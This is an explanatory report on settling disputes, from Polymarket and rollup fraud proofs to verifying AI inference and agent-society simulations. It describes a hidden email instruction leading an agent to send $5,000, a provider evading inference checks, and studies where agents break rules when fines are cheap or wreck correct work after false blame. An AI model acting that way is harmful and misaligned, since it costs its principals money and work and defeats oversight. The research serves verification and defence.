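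The lopsided vote doesn't show that the wording was clear, because voters earn money by predicting the majority, and Polymarket had just told them in a note which answer to expect. One losing trader argued that UMA's voters had to follow the note even if they thought it ridiculous. The concentration of voting power also mattered. LeoDex's *Polymarket splits Strategy bitcoin contracts on May vs. June disclosure timing* reports that the four largest "No" voters had more than 25 times the weight of the whole "Yes" side. The largest, with 3.11 million votes, was borntoolate.eth, the same name that appeared in the minerals vote.

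A related contract with a deadline of 30 June paid out "Yes". This result fits either interpretation of the May contract, since a sale in May is also a sale by the end of June.

Two traders sued Polymarket on 3 July, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They argue that the company changed the contract by requiring confirmation by the deadline. A court could consider what a reasonable trader would have understood from the original wording, while UMA's penalty depends only on which answer won.

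Disputes like this have become common. The Defiant counted more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket markets by early June 2026, more than in all of 2025. In a $237 million market in 2025, people argued about whether Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes were a suit. A year later, they argued about whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Sometimes none of the available answers fits the facts. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, which had two declared winners although the market allowed only one.

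Liu and colleagues propose letting a trusted second panel review suspicious votes and slash voters who backed a plainly false answer, with the money going to the people harmed. Voters' stakes would stay locked for a while after settlement, much as on Polkadot. In simulations with an average checking cost of $1 per voter, rewards of up to about $120 were enough to secure 99% of the markets the system could accept. A second panel might have helped in the minerals case, because it could have established that no deal existed. But the proposal excludes ambiguous questions, because a panel can't fairly slash voters when a question has no correct answer.

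Kalshi, a Polymarket competitor regulated in the United States, settles disputes itself under rules filed with a federal agency. This keeps anonymous token holders from voting on their own bets, but it doesn't make a market's wording any clearer. Kalshi's staff would still have to decide whether a sale in May counts if the company announces it in June.

### Clear conduct and unclear rules for AI agents

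An AI agent usually leaves a detailed record of its actions, so disputes about agents could often resemble the Strategy market. People may agree on what the agent did but disagree about whether it broke a rule. The table gives invented examples.

| What the record shows | The rule | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emailed a price list to a freelance designer | Do not send confidential data outside the company | Whether a freelancer is outside the company |
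| The agent finished a report on Friday, but the client first had access on Monday | Deliver the report by Friday | Whether finishing it counts as delivering it |
| The agent cancelled an order after a manager wrote "sounds good" | Get approval before cancelling | Whether the reply was an approval |
| The agent bought software for $480, and tax brought the bill to $520 | Spend no more than $500 | Whether the limit includes tax |

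Neither more logging nor repeating a calculation would settle any of these cases. Software could not apply the spending limit correctly, for example, until somebody said whether it included tax. The minerals market was different, because better evidence about the negotiations could have helped.

A vote with UMA's penalties would be a poor way to settle such disputes. Suppose ten voters think the freelancer was part of the company, but each expects the others to take the stricter view. They could all vote to slash the agent, and anyone who voted that it was innocent would lose money too. Replacing the people with AI models would not remove this incentive if the models' operators also earned rewards for matching the majority.

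A milder approach, modeled on UMA's "too early" and even-split options, would let voters on an agent's case find the rule unclear. The stake would then be returned, and the operator would be asked to rewrite the rule. People would still disagree about when to use this option, and operators of guilty agents would always ask for it. But voters could avoid declaring an agent guilty merely for lack of another option.

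The timing of clarifications matters at least as much. While the Strategy market was still in dispute, Galaxy Research recommended fixing a market's criteria when it opens. Under the same approach, an agent would be judged by the rules it could have read when it acted, and any later clarification would apply only to later conduct. Nechepurenko already pairs each proposal with the version of the rules in force just before it, so the necessary records can exist. The drawback is that an agent that found a loophole would keep its stake the first time, even if it had clearly defeated the rule's purpose.

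## Disputes settled by recomputing: rollups and AI model outputs

UMA settles disputes by vote because no program can work out whether two governments have made a deal. A dispute about the result of a calculation is easier to settle, since anyone can repeat the calculation and nobody has to guess how the majority will vote. Rollups, a type of blockchain, already use this method to decide who loses a bond. Researchers have adapted it to AI models, where two computers can get different results even when both run the model correctly.

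### Halving a disputed calculation

Computation on Ethereum is expensive, so a rollup runs its transactions on other computers and posts the results to Ethereum. Those results determine how much money each user may withdraw. A false result could let someone withdraw other people's money, so whoever posts a result deposits a bond. Others then have about a week to submit a fraud proof, which is evidence that the result is wrong. If nobody does, Ethereum accepts the result.

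A false "Yes" on UMA stands if enough voters support it, but a single honest checker is enough to defeat a false result on a rollup. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) points out that this protection is weaker when cheating seems unlikely, because each checker then has an incentive to assume that somebody else has checked.

The window is long because an attacker might try to keep challenges out of Ethereum's blocks, as SilentCicero explains on an Ethereum research forum. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an honest party on Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, needs to place at most about 60 transactions in the roughly 50,000 blocks Ethereum produces in a week. It also puts the money an attacker could steal at around $10 billion, so a short window would be risky.

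Repeating a whole day's transactions on Ethereum would defeat the purpose of a rollup, so the two sides first find the exact step on which they disagree. Suppose Ben posts the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and Carla starts from the same point but gets a different result. Ben states what he had after step 512. If Carla had the same, the disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. After ten such halvings, one step is left. A contract on Ethereum then performs that step to determine who was right.

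Real disputes are much larger, but each doubling in size adds only one halving. According to *BoLD*, a technical description of the Arbitrum rollup's dispute system, a posted result can cover up to 2²⁶ blocks, each with up to 2⁴² steps. That makes about 3 × 10²⁰ steps, which 68 halvings reduce to one. The system does this in three stages, because a single list of checkpoints for all the steps in one block would take 4.35 terabytes.

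### The cost of a false challenge

The table gives the current terms on Arbitrum One and on OP Mainnet, the Optimism project's main rollup. The OP Mainnet figures come from the *OP Mainnet* page on L2BEAT, a site that monitors rollups, and from Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*. They apply after an upgrade on 24 September 2026. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives the bonds on Arbitrum One.

| | OP Mainnet | Arbitrum One |
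|---|---|---|
| Bond for posting a result | 0.08 ETH | 3,600 ETH |
| Further bonds in a dispute | About 9.5% more at each move, up to 60 ETH | 555 ETH, then 79 ETH |
| Time to dispute | 3.5 days on each side's clock | 6.4 days |
| Who receives a lost bond | Whoever refuted the claim | Arbitrum's treasury, with 1% for the defenders |

On OP Mainnet, someone who challenges a correct result and then gives up loses about 0.09 ETH. If they play all 73 moves, they lose about 361 ETH. On Arbitrum One, a challenger has to post a rival result with its own bond of 3,600 ETH, and loses a total of 4,234 ETH if they continue to the last step. An update to *AIP*, the proposal that introduced BoLD, cut the challenge bonds from 1,110 ETH to 634 ETH, though the older figure appears in Arbitrum's documentation.

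People who are right get their bonds back, but they need enough money to post them in the first place. Optimism's *OP-Challenger explainer* warns that the honest side needs more ETH in total than the attacker, or it may run out during a dispute. A body called the Guardian can then intervene manually. Arbitrum lets strangers pool their money to defend a result. The computing costs only around $2.50 per stage of a dispute on a rented machine.

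Smaller networks have trouble copying these terms. Arbitrum's developers recommended keeping an approved list of validators on Arbitrum Nova, which held about $46 million at the time, compared with $17 billion on Arbitrum One. Bonds large enough to deter attacks would have been a significant share of the funds on Nova, and few people would have had a reason to post them. Smaller bonds would have made it cheap to delay everyone's withdrawals.

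### Delay by repeated challenges

A challenger who is certain to lose can still do harm by delaying withdrawals that depend on the disputed result. Arbitrum (2024) estimated that a one-week delay for the $3.4 billion then on Arbitrum One would cost about $3.27 million, assuming the money could have earned 5% a year elsewhere. It recommended a bond of more than $3.7 million, so that an attacker would lose more than the delay cost users. For someone withdrawing $10,000, a week costs about $10. These users have done nothing wrong, but they are not automatically repaid, because the attacker's bond goes to the treasury.

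Before BoLD, Arbitrum's dispute system made honest parties defend a result against one challenger at a time, so an attacker could prolong the delay by posting more bonds. BoLD ties each bond to a claim instead of a person, so anyone can defend a correct claim, and all challenges to it run at once.

Timers limit the delay. A claim's timer runs only while no conflicting claim exists. When the two sides split a claim, its timer also gains the smaller of the times accumulated by the two halves. Once the total reaches 6.4 days, Ethereum can confirm the claim. Opponents can stop a timer by replying, but they can no longer reply once Ethereum has checked the last step. The proposal sets the limit at two periods of 6.4 days plus a two-day grace period, or just under 15 days. Posting ten false results would cost an attacker ten bonds of 3,600 ETH each and would delay withdrawals no longer than posting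 one.

Defenders receive only 1% of the confiscated money because an attacker can also play the defender. If defenders received half, an attacker could post both the false result and the correct one, then recover half of the lost bond. The attacker's cost of causing a delay would fall by almost half.

Optimism took that risk by giving winners the whole bond. L2BEAT notes that an attacker's own accounts could play against each other, paying only transaction fees. On OP Mainnet, the time extensions in a full-length dispute can total more than ten days, on top of the two clocks. But results there don't depend on one another, so a user whose withdrawal is stuck behind a disputed result can use a later one.

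### Optimism's fallback of August 2024

All of this assumes that the contracts that settle disputes work correctly, and Optimism's did not at first. OP Mainnet opened its dispute game to everyone in June 2024 (The Block, *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization*, 2024). Two months later, the Optimism Foundation closed it because audits had found several vulnerabilities (The Block, *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits*, 2024). Until developers could fix them, only a trusted company, OP Labs, could post results.

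One of the audits, by Code4rena (2024), had found 16 vulnerabilities in 1,847 lines of code and rated five of them as high risk. In *Upgrade Proposal #10*, Mofi explains the most important ones on behalf of OP Labs, including two that could have cost honest people their bonds. In the first, an attacker could refute a correct result for block 13 by presenting a calculation that continued to block 14. In the second, honest challengers near the end of a game received less extra time than they had to wait before the last step, so they could lose their bonds even though the game reached the right result.

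Mofi rates the second flaw as medium because it occurs only at the very end of a game. But the bonds are largest at that point, at up to 60 ETH a move. Under the current rules, the extension before the final step is 27 hours, which covers the 24-hour waiting period.

Nobody had exploited the flaws, and Mofi maintains that users' money was never at risk. The fallback still delayed users, because it invalidated all pending withdrawals. Someone who had started a withdrawal six days before the repair would have waited 13 days in total. The repair was due on 11 September 2024. One commenter objected that the repair had not been audited by outsiders, and that a system often in fallback relies mainly on the honesty of the people who control it.

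Auditors have kept finding flaws. *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* describes some that they reported on 27 January 2026 in a backup program for OP Mainnet's disputes. Developers had fixed them by 19 February and published the fixes on 26 March. A version of that program now handles the main disputes. *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes two more flaws, which the developers fixed in a November 2025 upgrade. It also describes their general approach of assuming that the system contains bugs and putting other safeguards around it.

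Delayed payment is one of those safeguards. The winner of a dispute on OP Mainnet can't collect the loser's bond for several days. If the Guardian rejects the game as faulty during that time, the contract returns every bond to its depositor. This protects an honest party who lost because of a bug, much as Polkadot's 27-day wait protects validators. It also refunds an attacker who used the bug, unless administrators recover the money by hand. In 2024, Mofi still described rejecting a game as a way to seize the attacker's bonds.

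Arbitrum found its most serious problems before launch. Code4rena's *Arbitrum BoLD Findings & Analysis Report* (2024) lists two high-risk flaws. One could have prevented honest parties from recovering their bonds after the required amount was reduced, and the other could have let a false claim use time that a correct one had accumulated. BoLD went live eight months later, on 12 February 2025. Bonds can go to the wrong people even without bugs. Base, a rollup that uses Optimism's software, documents moves that cause this even though they lead to the correct result.

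### When honest computers disagree

A company that runs AI models for others could similarly post a bond on the claim that it ran a certain model on a certain input and got a certain output. Customers usually can't check this, and the provider can save money by secretly using a smaller model or storing the model's numbers less precisely (quantization).

Rollup disputes work because every correct computer gets exactly the same result. AI models mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic:

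$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

$$100{,}000{,}000 + (-100{,}000{,}000 + 1) = 0$$

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so in the second line the computer rounds −99,999,999 back to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums into parts and add the parts in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the timing, so the same GPU can give slightly different answers on two runs.

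If the rule required an exact match, an honest provider could lose its bond to an honest challenger with a different GPU. The halving game would find a specific operation on which they differed, so the evidence would look as conclusive as two conflicting signatures. A similar problem can arise without any difference in hardware. OpenZeppelin's audit of Taiko, another rollup, found that if one honest participant submitted a valid proof shortly before a deadline and another did so shortly after, their records would differ, and the mismatch would cause the system to freeze.

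Rounding differences are usually far too small to matter, but they can change the text a language model produces. The model scores every possible next word. If two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and everything after it may then differ. A provider and a challenger could therefore get quite different texts even though both ran the right model.

### Identical results, fingerprints and tolerances

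*opML* (2024) applied the rollup method to machine learning and presented it as cheaper than cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly. According to *Fortytwo* (2025), a paper on a different way of getting reliable answers from models, opML could handle models with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Challengers forfeited a stake if their dispute proved frivolous. A service based on the method had processed millions of requests without a successful attack, but that record would not include fake answers that nobody checked. *Fortytwo* considers the typical seven-day wait for challenges too long for most uses. Customers get their answer at once, but they may act on it long before they can be sure of it.

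*Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, uses a software library called RepOps to make every computer perform its arithmetic in the same order, so honest results match to the last bit. Several providers run the same program, and if their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute down to one operation. The referee reaches the right answer if at least one provider is honest. According to the paper, providers could fail together, for example if they all rent machines in the same data centre. The referee can't run on Ethereum yet because Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

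With an exact match, nobody has to choose a tolerance, and any difference shows that somebody departed from the rules, but not why. A provider who installed the standard library by mistake would look the same as one who had swapped the model, just as Ankr's maintenance error looked the same as an attack on Ethereum. The library needed for exact matches is also somewhat slower than the chip makers' own software.

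*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a check that allows for small differences in results between GPUs. While the model generates text, the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (pieces of words). The checker then runs the same model on the finished text and compares fingerprints. In tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and it produced no false positives.

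*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers contributed by many parties, used TOPLOC to decide on rewards and penalties. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, since the checker didn't have to produce the text token by token. The project could also check a random sample of batches, and contributors didn't know which ones it would pick, so they had a reason to do all of them properly.

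The most detailed study of tolerances is *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the EuroSys conference in April 2026. *TAO* treats a model as a chain of 1,000 to 5,000 operations, each with its own tolerance. To set the tolerances, the researchers ran each model on 50 inputs and several types of GPU, and recorded how far the results of each operation differed. Because an operation produces many numbers, they recorded the median difference, the 90th percentile and so on. The tolerance for each of these measures is three times the largest value they saw. For example, if the largest median difference for an operation was 0.000001, the tolerance for the median is 0.000003.

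A challenger whose result differs by more than the tolerance can start a dispute. After 11 to 13 halvings, one operation remains, and there are two ways to judge it. The cheap way uses a mathematical limit on rounding errors. For a sum of $n$ numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the computed sum $\hat{s}$ and the true sum $s$ satisfy

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|, \qquad u = 2^{-24}.$$

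For the three numbers in the example above, the limit is about 24. Both 1 and 0 pass, as they should, but so would a wrong result of 20. Yao and colleagues therefore prefer a tighter limit, which assumes that rounding errors are random and holds with a probability of at least 99.93% for each sum.

The second way is a committee vote. Each member repeats the operation and compares the result with the measured tolerances, which for language models are 100 to 1,000 times stricter than the mathematical limits. Unlike UMA's voters, committee members can compute the answer themselves, but the method still assumes that most of them are honest.

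Yao and colleagues acted as a cheating provider and tried to change a model's answer through many small alterations that each stayed within the permitted range. This never worked against the stricter, measured tolerances. On Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts against the tighter mathematical limits and up to 12.6% against the simple worst-case limits.

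| Method | What counts as a match | Reported errors | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *opML* | Same result at the disputed step | No known successful attack | Wait of about seven days |
| *Verde* | Identical to the last bit | None from rounding if everyone uses the library | Special software library, several providers |
| *TOPLOC* | Similar fingerprint | All changes detected, no false accusations | 258 bytes per 32 tokens |
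| *TAO* | Within the tolerance of each operation | No false disputes in 1,000 honest runs | 0.3% more time, and 0.39 to 1.24 model runs per dispute |

The figures in the last row compare well with those for cryptographic proofs. According to Yao and colleagues, a proof for a large language model takes tens of minutes to produce and can require up to a terabyte of memory. But a proof needs no challenge window and can keep the model secret. Recomputing requires the challenger to have the model and the input. That suits open models, which anyone can download, but a company with a secret model would have to give approved checkers access to it. *opp/ai* (2024) raises the same concern about private data, since a challenger can't recompute an answer without seeing the question.

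### How far to trust a rate of zero

Finding no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs is encouraging, but a true rate of 0.1% would often produce the same result. With 95% confidence, the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 false disputes per million requests.

New equipment is a more specific risk. Yao and colleagues measured their tolerances on four types of GPU and acknowledge that results from a new chip or software version could fall outside them. Providers who had upgraded would then face all the false disputes, and the committee might not correct the error because it applies the same tolerances. Yao and colleagues sensibly suggest measuring tolerances for new equipment and updating them when differences prove harmless. A provider would be wise not to post a bond on a new chip until its tolerances have been measured.

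The experiments also used 32-bit arithmetic, while many commercial services run models at lower precision to save money. TAO allows this if the provider declares it, but each configuration needs its own tolerances.

Yao and colleagues set the minimum penalty as Qazi does, by dividing the gain from cheating by the detection gap. Suppose an honest answer costs 10 cents to produce and a smaller model could fake it for 4 cents. If checkers examine 5% of answers and miss one in 1,000 of the fakes they examine, a penalty of about $1.20 is enough without false positives. If 0.3% of honest answers are wrongly penalized, the minimum penalty rises to $1.28, and an honest provider expects to lose 0.4 cents per answer. At 3%, the penalty rises to about $3.00 and the expected loss to 9 cents, nearly the cost of producing the answer. Numerical checks can therefore work with small penalties, but only while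 false positives are much rarer than checks.

The design could encourage false positives in random audits, because committee members earn a fee if they clear the provider and a share of the penalty if they convict. When that share is larger than the fee, they earn more by convicting. Yao and colleagues assume that most members are honest, so this incentive would not decide cases, but paying the same amount for either verdict would remove it.

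### Correct outputs and forbidden acts

Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills reads an email with a hidden instruction and sends $5,000 to a stranger. A checker runs the same model on the same email, gets the same payment order, and correctly clears the provider, which ran the model it had promised. The check doesn't settle whether the company had authorised such payments, or whether the agent's operator should lose a bond for failing to block the instruction.

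A provider could also lose its bond without having done any harm. If it had secretly used a different model that refused to make the payment, the company would have kept its $5,000, but the check would still have shown a breach. The penalty would be correct, because the bond guaranteed that the provider would use a particular model, not that the results would be good.

Recomputing also doesn't check whether the input was true. If the agent read a false invoice, recomputing will reproduce the decision to pay it. Yao and colleagues propose extending the method to a long series of decisions by first finding the earliest one that differs. But an agent's later decisions often depend on replies from websites and people, which a checker can take from a record but can't reproduce.

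Some rules about conduct are simple enough to check automatically. If the company had forbidden any payment above $1,000, software could compare the amount with the limit, and everyone who ran the check would get the same answer. A ban on "suspicious" payments would require someone to judge the invoice, because rerunning the model would only confirm that the agent had decided to pay it.

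## False reports in a simulated society of AI agents

If everyone holds the same record of a payment, anyone can check it against a limit. But often one company keeps the record, and the others have to trust it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested what happens when that company lies. They placed ten AI agents in a simulated town and compared several ways of enforcing its rules, in four studies with 79 main runs. They pre-registered each study, fixing its hypotheses and design before the main runs began. In the last study, a dishonest organisation that controlled the log punished agents for crimes that never happened.

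### A town with four crimes

Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town is a smaller, rebuilt version of an earlier simulation. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five towns for 15 days, four with one language model each and a fifth with a mixture. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but the complaints had no consequences. In the town run on xAI's Grok, all ten agents died within four days, apparently because they ran out of energy. That town had also been extremely violent, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a Grok model for all their agents, as the hardest case.

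Each agent takes a turn every game hour and chooses among 39 actions, such as talking, working and voting. Four of the actions are crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Agents earn credits by working and spend them on energy. From the second study on, an agent also earned 80 points of Influence for each punch or act of intimidation, which affected how much its work paid.

The main conditions differ in what happens when an agent attempts a crime:

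- With no enforcement, the crime takes effect and carries no penalty.
- With refusal beforehand, software checks each action against the rules and blocks all four crimes.
- With sanctions after witness reports, a victim or witness can report the crime. The simulation upholds a report of a real crime with a fixed probability, such as 48.6% for intimidation and 30% for punching. These figures come from how often police in New South Wales take legal action.
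- With sanctions after signed proof, every action enters a record with a digital signature. The simulation upholds a report whenever it finds the signed entry for the crime.

The researchers truthfully told the agents in their prompts which kind of enforcement applied. The signed record and the refusals run on CoordX, a system the researchers designed themselves.

Signing actions made little difference when nothing acted on the signatures. In Study 1, runs averaged 8.7 crimes with signatures and 12.3 without. There were only three runs of each kind, and crimes per run ranged from 0 to 33, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

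### One agent committed most of the crimes

In Study 2, agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime. The table shows totals for five runs of each condition, and each run lasted three game days.

| | Crimes | By the agent Anchor | By the other nine | Reports | Reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions, witness reports | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
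| Sanctions, signed proof | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal beforehand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sanction conditions had more crimes than the condition without enforcement, but this is poor evidence that sanctions cause crime. The whole increase came from Anchor, an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". Totals also varied widely between runs with identical rules. The five runs with signed proof had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes, so one unusual run could account for the entire difference.

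The other nine agents committed fewer crimes under sanctions. In the condition with signed proof, the sanctions themselves can hardly explain the drop, because the simulation upheld only 11 reports in five runs. The announcement may have mattered more, since the prompt in that condition included the line "a reported crime is always proven". Chance could also explain the drop, because the nine agents together committed only about two crimes per run.

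In Study 2, agents reported just 16% of crimes in one sanction condition and 4% in the other, so the study barely tested sanctions. In Study 3, agents could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of all crimes.

| Five runs of two game days | Witness reports | Signed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports upheld | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
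| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

The difference between 92% and 42% comes largely from the simulation's design. No agent gave or weighed testimony. Instead, the simulation decided outcomes at random, with a 48.6% probability for intimidation, the most common crime, so a result near 42% was expected. The figures measure how much a perfect record improves on human police work, not how reliable AI agents are as witnesses.

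The simulation could not punish an innocent agent in either condition, because it upheld only reports that matched a real crime. It rejected three reports in the condition with signed proof because they matched no crime. In Polinsky and Shavell's terms, the first three studies varied the chance of wrongly acquitting the guilty and kept the chance of wrongly convicting the innocent at zero.

### Why the sanctions did not deter

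Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in Study 3 and still committed 86% of the crimes. In the median case, a sanctioned agent offended again one game hour later, on its next turn. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime by the same agent, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, when the agent had little time left to offend again.

One explanation is that crime still paid. An act of intimidation gained 80 and an upheld report cost the offender 210, but agents reported only a third of crimes. Even with signed proof, the expected penalty was therefore lower than the gain:

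$$0.33 \times 210 \approx 69 < 80$$

With witness reports, it was only about 34. By Becker's reasoning, a calculating offender would have kept offending in both conditions. With signed proof, a reporting rate above 38% or a penalty above about 240 would have deterred such an offender.

But Anchor doesn't seem to have weighed gains against penalties. Study 2 included extra runs in which Influence had no effects, which removed most of the reason to intimidate anyone. Crimes fell in three of the six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, which its profile instructed it to seek. Alston and colleagues had warned of agents whose objective doesn't include the penalty. A larger fine might have deterred a greedy agent, but there is little reason to think it would have deterred Anchor.

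The result therefore doesn't generalise to all language-model agents, and other experiments have found that penalties do influence them. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models chose a supplier for a company under a regulation that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much. When the prompt stated the rule as a command, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. Adding an unlikely fine of $2,400 cut its compliance to 34%, and a likely fine of $7,200 restored it to 100%. The model seems to have treated the small fine as the price of breaking the rule. Other models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, followed the command whether or not the prompt mentioned the small fine.

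In that experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time when the regulation appeared as neutral information with a small fine. It complied 92% of the time after reading that another company had been fined. The comparison with the town is loose, because this was a different version of Grok making a single purchase, but the result suggests that Anchor's profile mattered more than anything common to Grok models.

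Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found a deterrent effect in *Law in Silico*. They gave models the profiles of 10,000 imaginary people and a temptation to steal, assault someone or take part in the sex trade. The models chose the crime less often when the profile led them to expect harsher punishment. These were older models playing people in one-off decisions, and they may have reproduced accounts of human behaviour from their training data. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that automated sanctions cut severe collusion in a simulated market from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban had no reliable effect.

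In these experiments, the model played a buyer, a citizen or a firm with something to lose. In the town, neither Anchor nor any other agent had an operator who could respond to fines. A real agent would have an operator who could rewrite its profile after the first few fines, so a penalty might work through the operator even if the agent ignored it.

### Attacks on agents that reported crimes

Offenders later committed crimes against the agents that had reported them, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe as retribution. Study 2 had 28 such crimes with witness reports and 33 with signed proof. Study 3 had 15 and 17, respectively.

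The counts are weak evidence of revenge. They make up between 10% and 14% of all crimes in each condition, and an offender choosing at random among the nine other agents would pick any particular one 11% of the time. Establishing a motive would require comparing how often an offender attacked the same agent before and after the report.

A simpler setting also provides evidence against revenge as a motive. In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared pot and may pay to punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next. But those agents had no profile that rewarded conflict. Whatever Anchor's motive was, agents that reported a crime got no protection from further crimes.

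A complete signed record could make reporters unnecessary. Software could search the record and penalise every crime it finds, much as anyone can submit two conflicting signatures on Ethereum. The expected penalty for intimidation would then be 210 instead of 69, and an offender would have no reporter to attack. Hyland-Wood and colleagues still required a report, so their studies don't show how agents would respond if every crime were penalised.

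### A host that convicts the innocent

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action and judged every report. Study 4 divided the agents among three organisations. A and B had three agents each, and C had four, including Anchor. Software was supposed to block all crimes, and agents could report any that got through.

In half of the runs, C hosted the platform, ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other half, each organisation checked actions for itself and kept its own copy of a signed record. C was honest in five runs of each arrangement and dishonest in the other five.

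When C was dishonest, it let its own agents' crimes through and deleted them from its log. Every four game hours, it also had one of its agents accuse a random agent from A or B of intimidation, for a total of 11 false reports per run. The researchers scripted all of this behavior, so it is not evidence that a language model would think of it.

| | Crimes by C's agents | Complaints about those crimes upheld | False reports upheld |
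|---|---|---|---|
| C hosts, honest | 0 | – | – |
| C hosts, dishonest | 71 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | – | – |
| Shared record, C dishonest | 0 | – | 0 of 55 |

Suppose C falsely accuses one of A's agents of intimidation. If C is the host, it checks its own log, declares the charge proven and imposes the sanction. A has no log to compare with C's. With the shared record, every organisation except A must confirm the charge before the agent is convicted. B searches its copy for an act of intimidation signed by A's agent and finds none. C can claim to have found one, but the report fails without B's confirmation.

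The same arrangement prevents C from shielding Anchor. An action takes effect only if every organisation other than the author's accepts it, so C's approval of its own agents' crimes has no effect. C approved such actions 79 times, and A and B refused them each time. In the EigenYields case, a delegator complained that the party receiving the slashed money had also controlled the slashing. The shared record separates those roles, because no organisation judges its own agents or can convict another organisation's agent alone.

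No innocent agent was convicted in the ten runs with a shared record, although C filed false reports in only five of them. The rates of 0% and 100% follow from the rules of each arrangement, so they do not estimate how often a dishonest host would succeed elsewhere. The researchers had listed these rates beforehand as checks that the simulation was working.

The researchers expected agents of A and B to stop reporting crimes once they saw that reports to a dishonest host achieved nothing. Instead, those agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. They didn't retaliate, and nobody proposed removing one of C's agents, although the rules allowed it. Anchor, one of C's agents, committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against other members of C. C rejected every complaint, including 15 from its own agents.

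Two game days may have been too short for the agents to lose faith in the host. But C upheld every report that its script had filed and none of the others, and an outside auditor could have noticed this pattern if C had been required to publish its decisions.

A false accusation can also do harm without any formal penalty. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which the agent had already done the work correctly or had taken over correct work. The agent then received a message blaming that work for a later problem. It couldn't access the facts needed to check this claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Of 14 models tested in Claude Code, the worst model damaged the correct work in 60% of runs. In one case, an agent blamed for a faulty security certificate removed the certificate, although it had recognised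 that this would take the secure website offline.

Mao and colleagues found that agents often accepted blame for faults they had not caused, which is a strong reason for a court not to treat an agent's admission of guilt as good evidence. Stronger models often damaged the work even after finding the evidence in its favour.

### What a signature leaves open

A signed entry proves that somebody used a particular key to record a particular action. In the town, this was enough to establish a crime, because each crime was a separate tool that no innocent action used. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) explains how the system handles more complex records. The participants choose a document, called a type, that fixes what each kind of entry means and which entries count. Each participant applies the type to its own copy of the entries, so participants with the same entries reach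 the same result.

The system leaves some disputes unresolved on purpose. If two participants act on the same item before seeing each other's entries, the system may accept both and label the result "contended". If a participant can't open an encrypted entry that a rule depends on, the system marks the result as unverified. That is a sensible basis for penalties, since a contract could require a verified breach before anyone loses a bond. But somebody still has to decide who should win a contended case.

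The record also can't show whether a message is misleading. Suppose one agent tells another that a shop is about to close, and the second agent sells its goods cheaply. The record proves who sent the message and when, but whether the sender lied, made a mistake or repeated a rumour depends on facts outside the record. Agents in the town could insult, deceive and conspire against one another through permitted messages, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't count these harms.

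*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market in which hostile agents tried to turn honest traders against one another. Honest agents could dismiss invented trades by checking the public ledger. The most damaging attack cited real trades and added false claims about motives, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. Such claims can be effective because the ledger cannot show why an agent made a trade. The attack also flooded the market with bait offers. Over 50 rounds, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367, though the bait offers may have caused part of that fall.

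The town's agents could only use the tools provided and couldn't attack CoordX itself, so the studies don't show what would happen if someone stole a key or found a fault in the software. As on Ethereum, a thief with an agent's key could create evidence that every honest organisation would accept. The researchers have done an internal security audit but have not published it, and they plan an external one.

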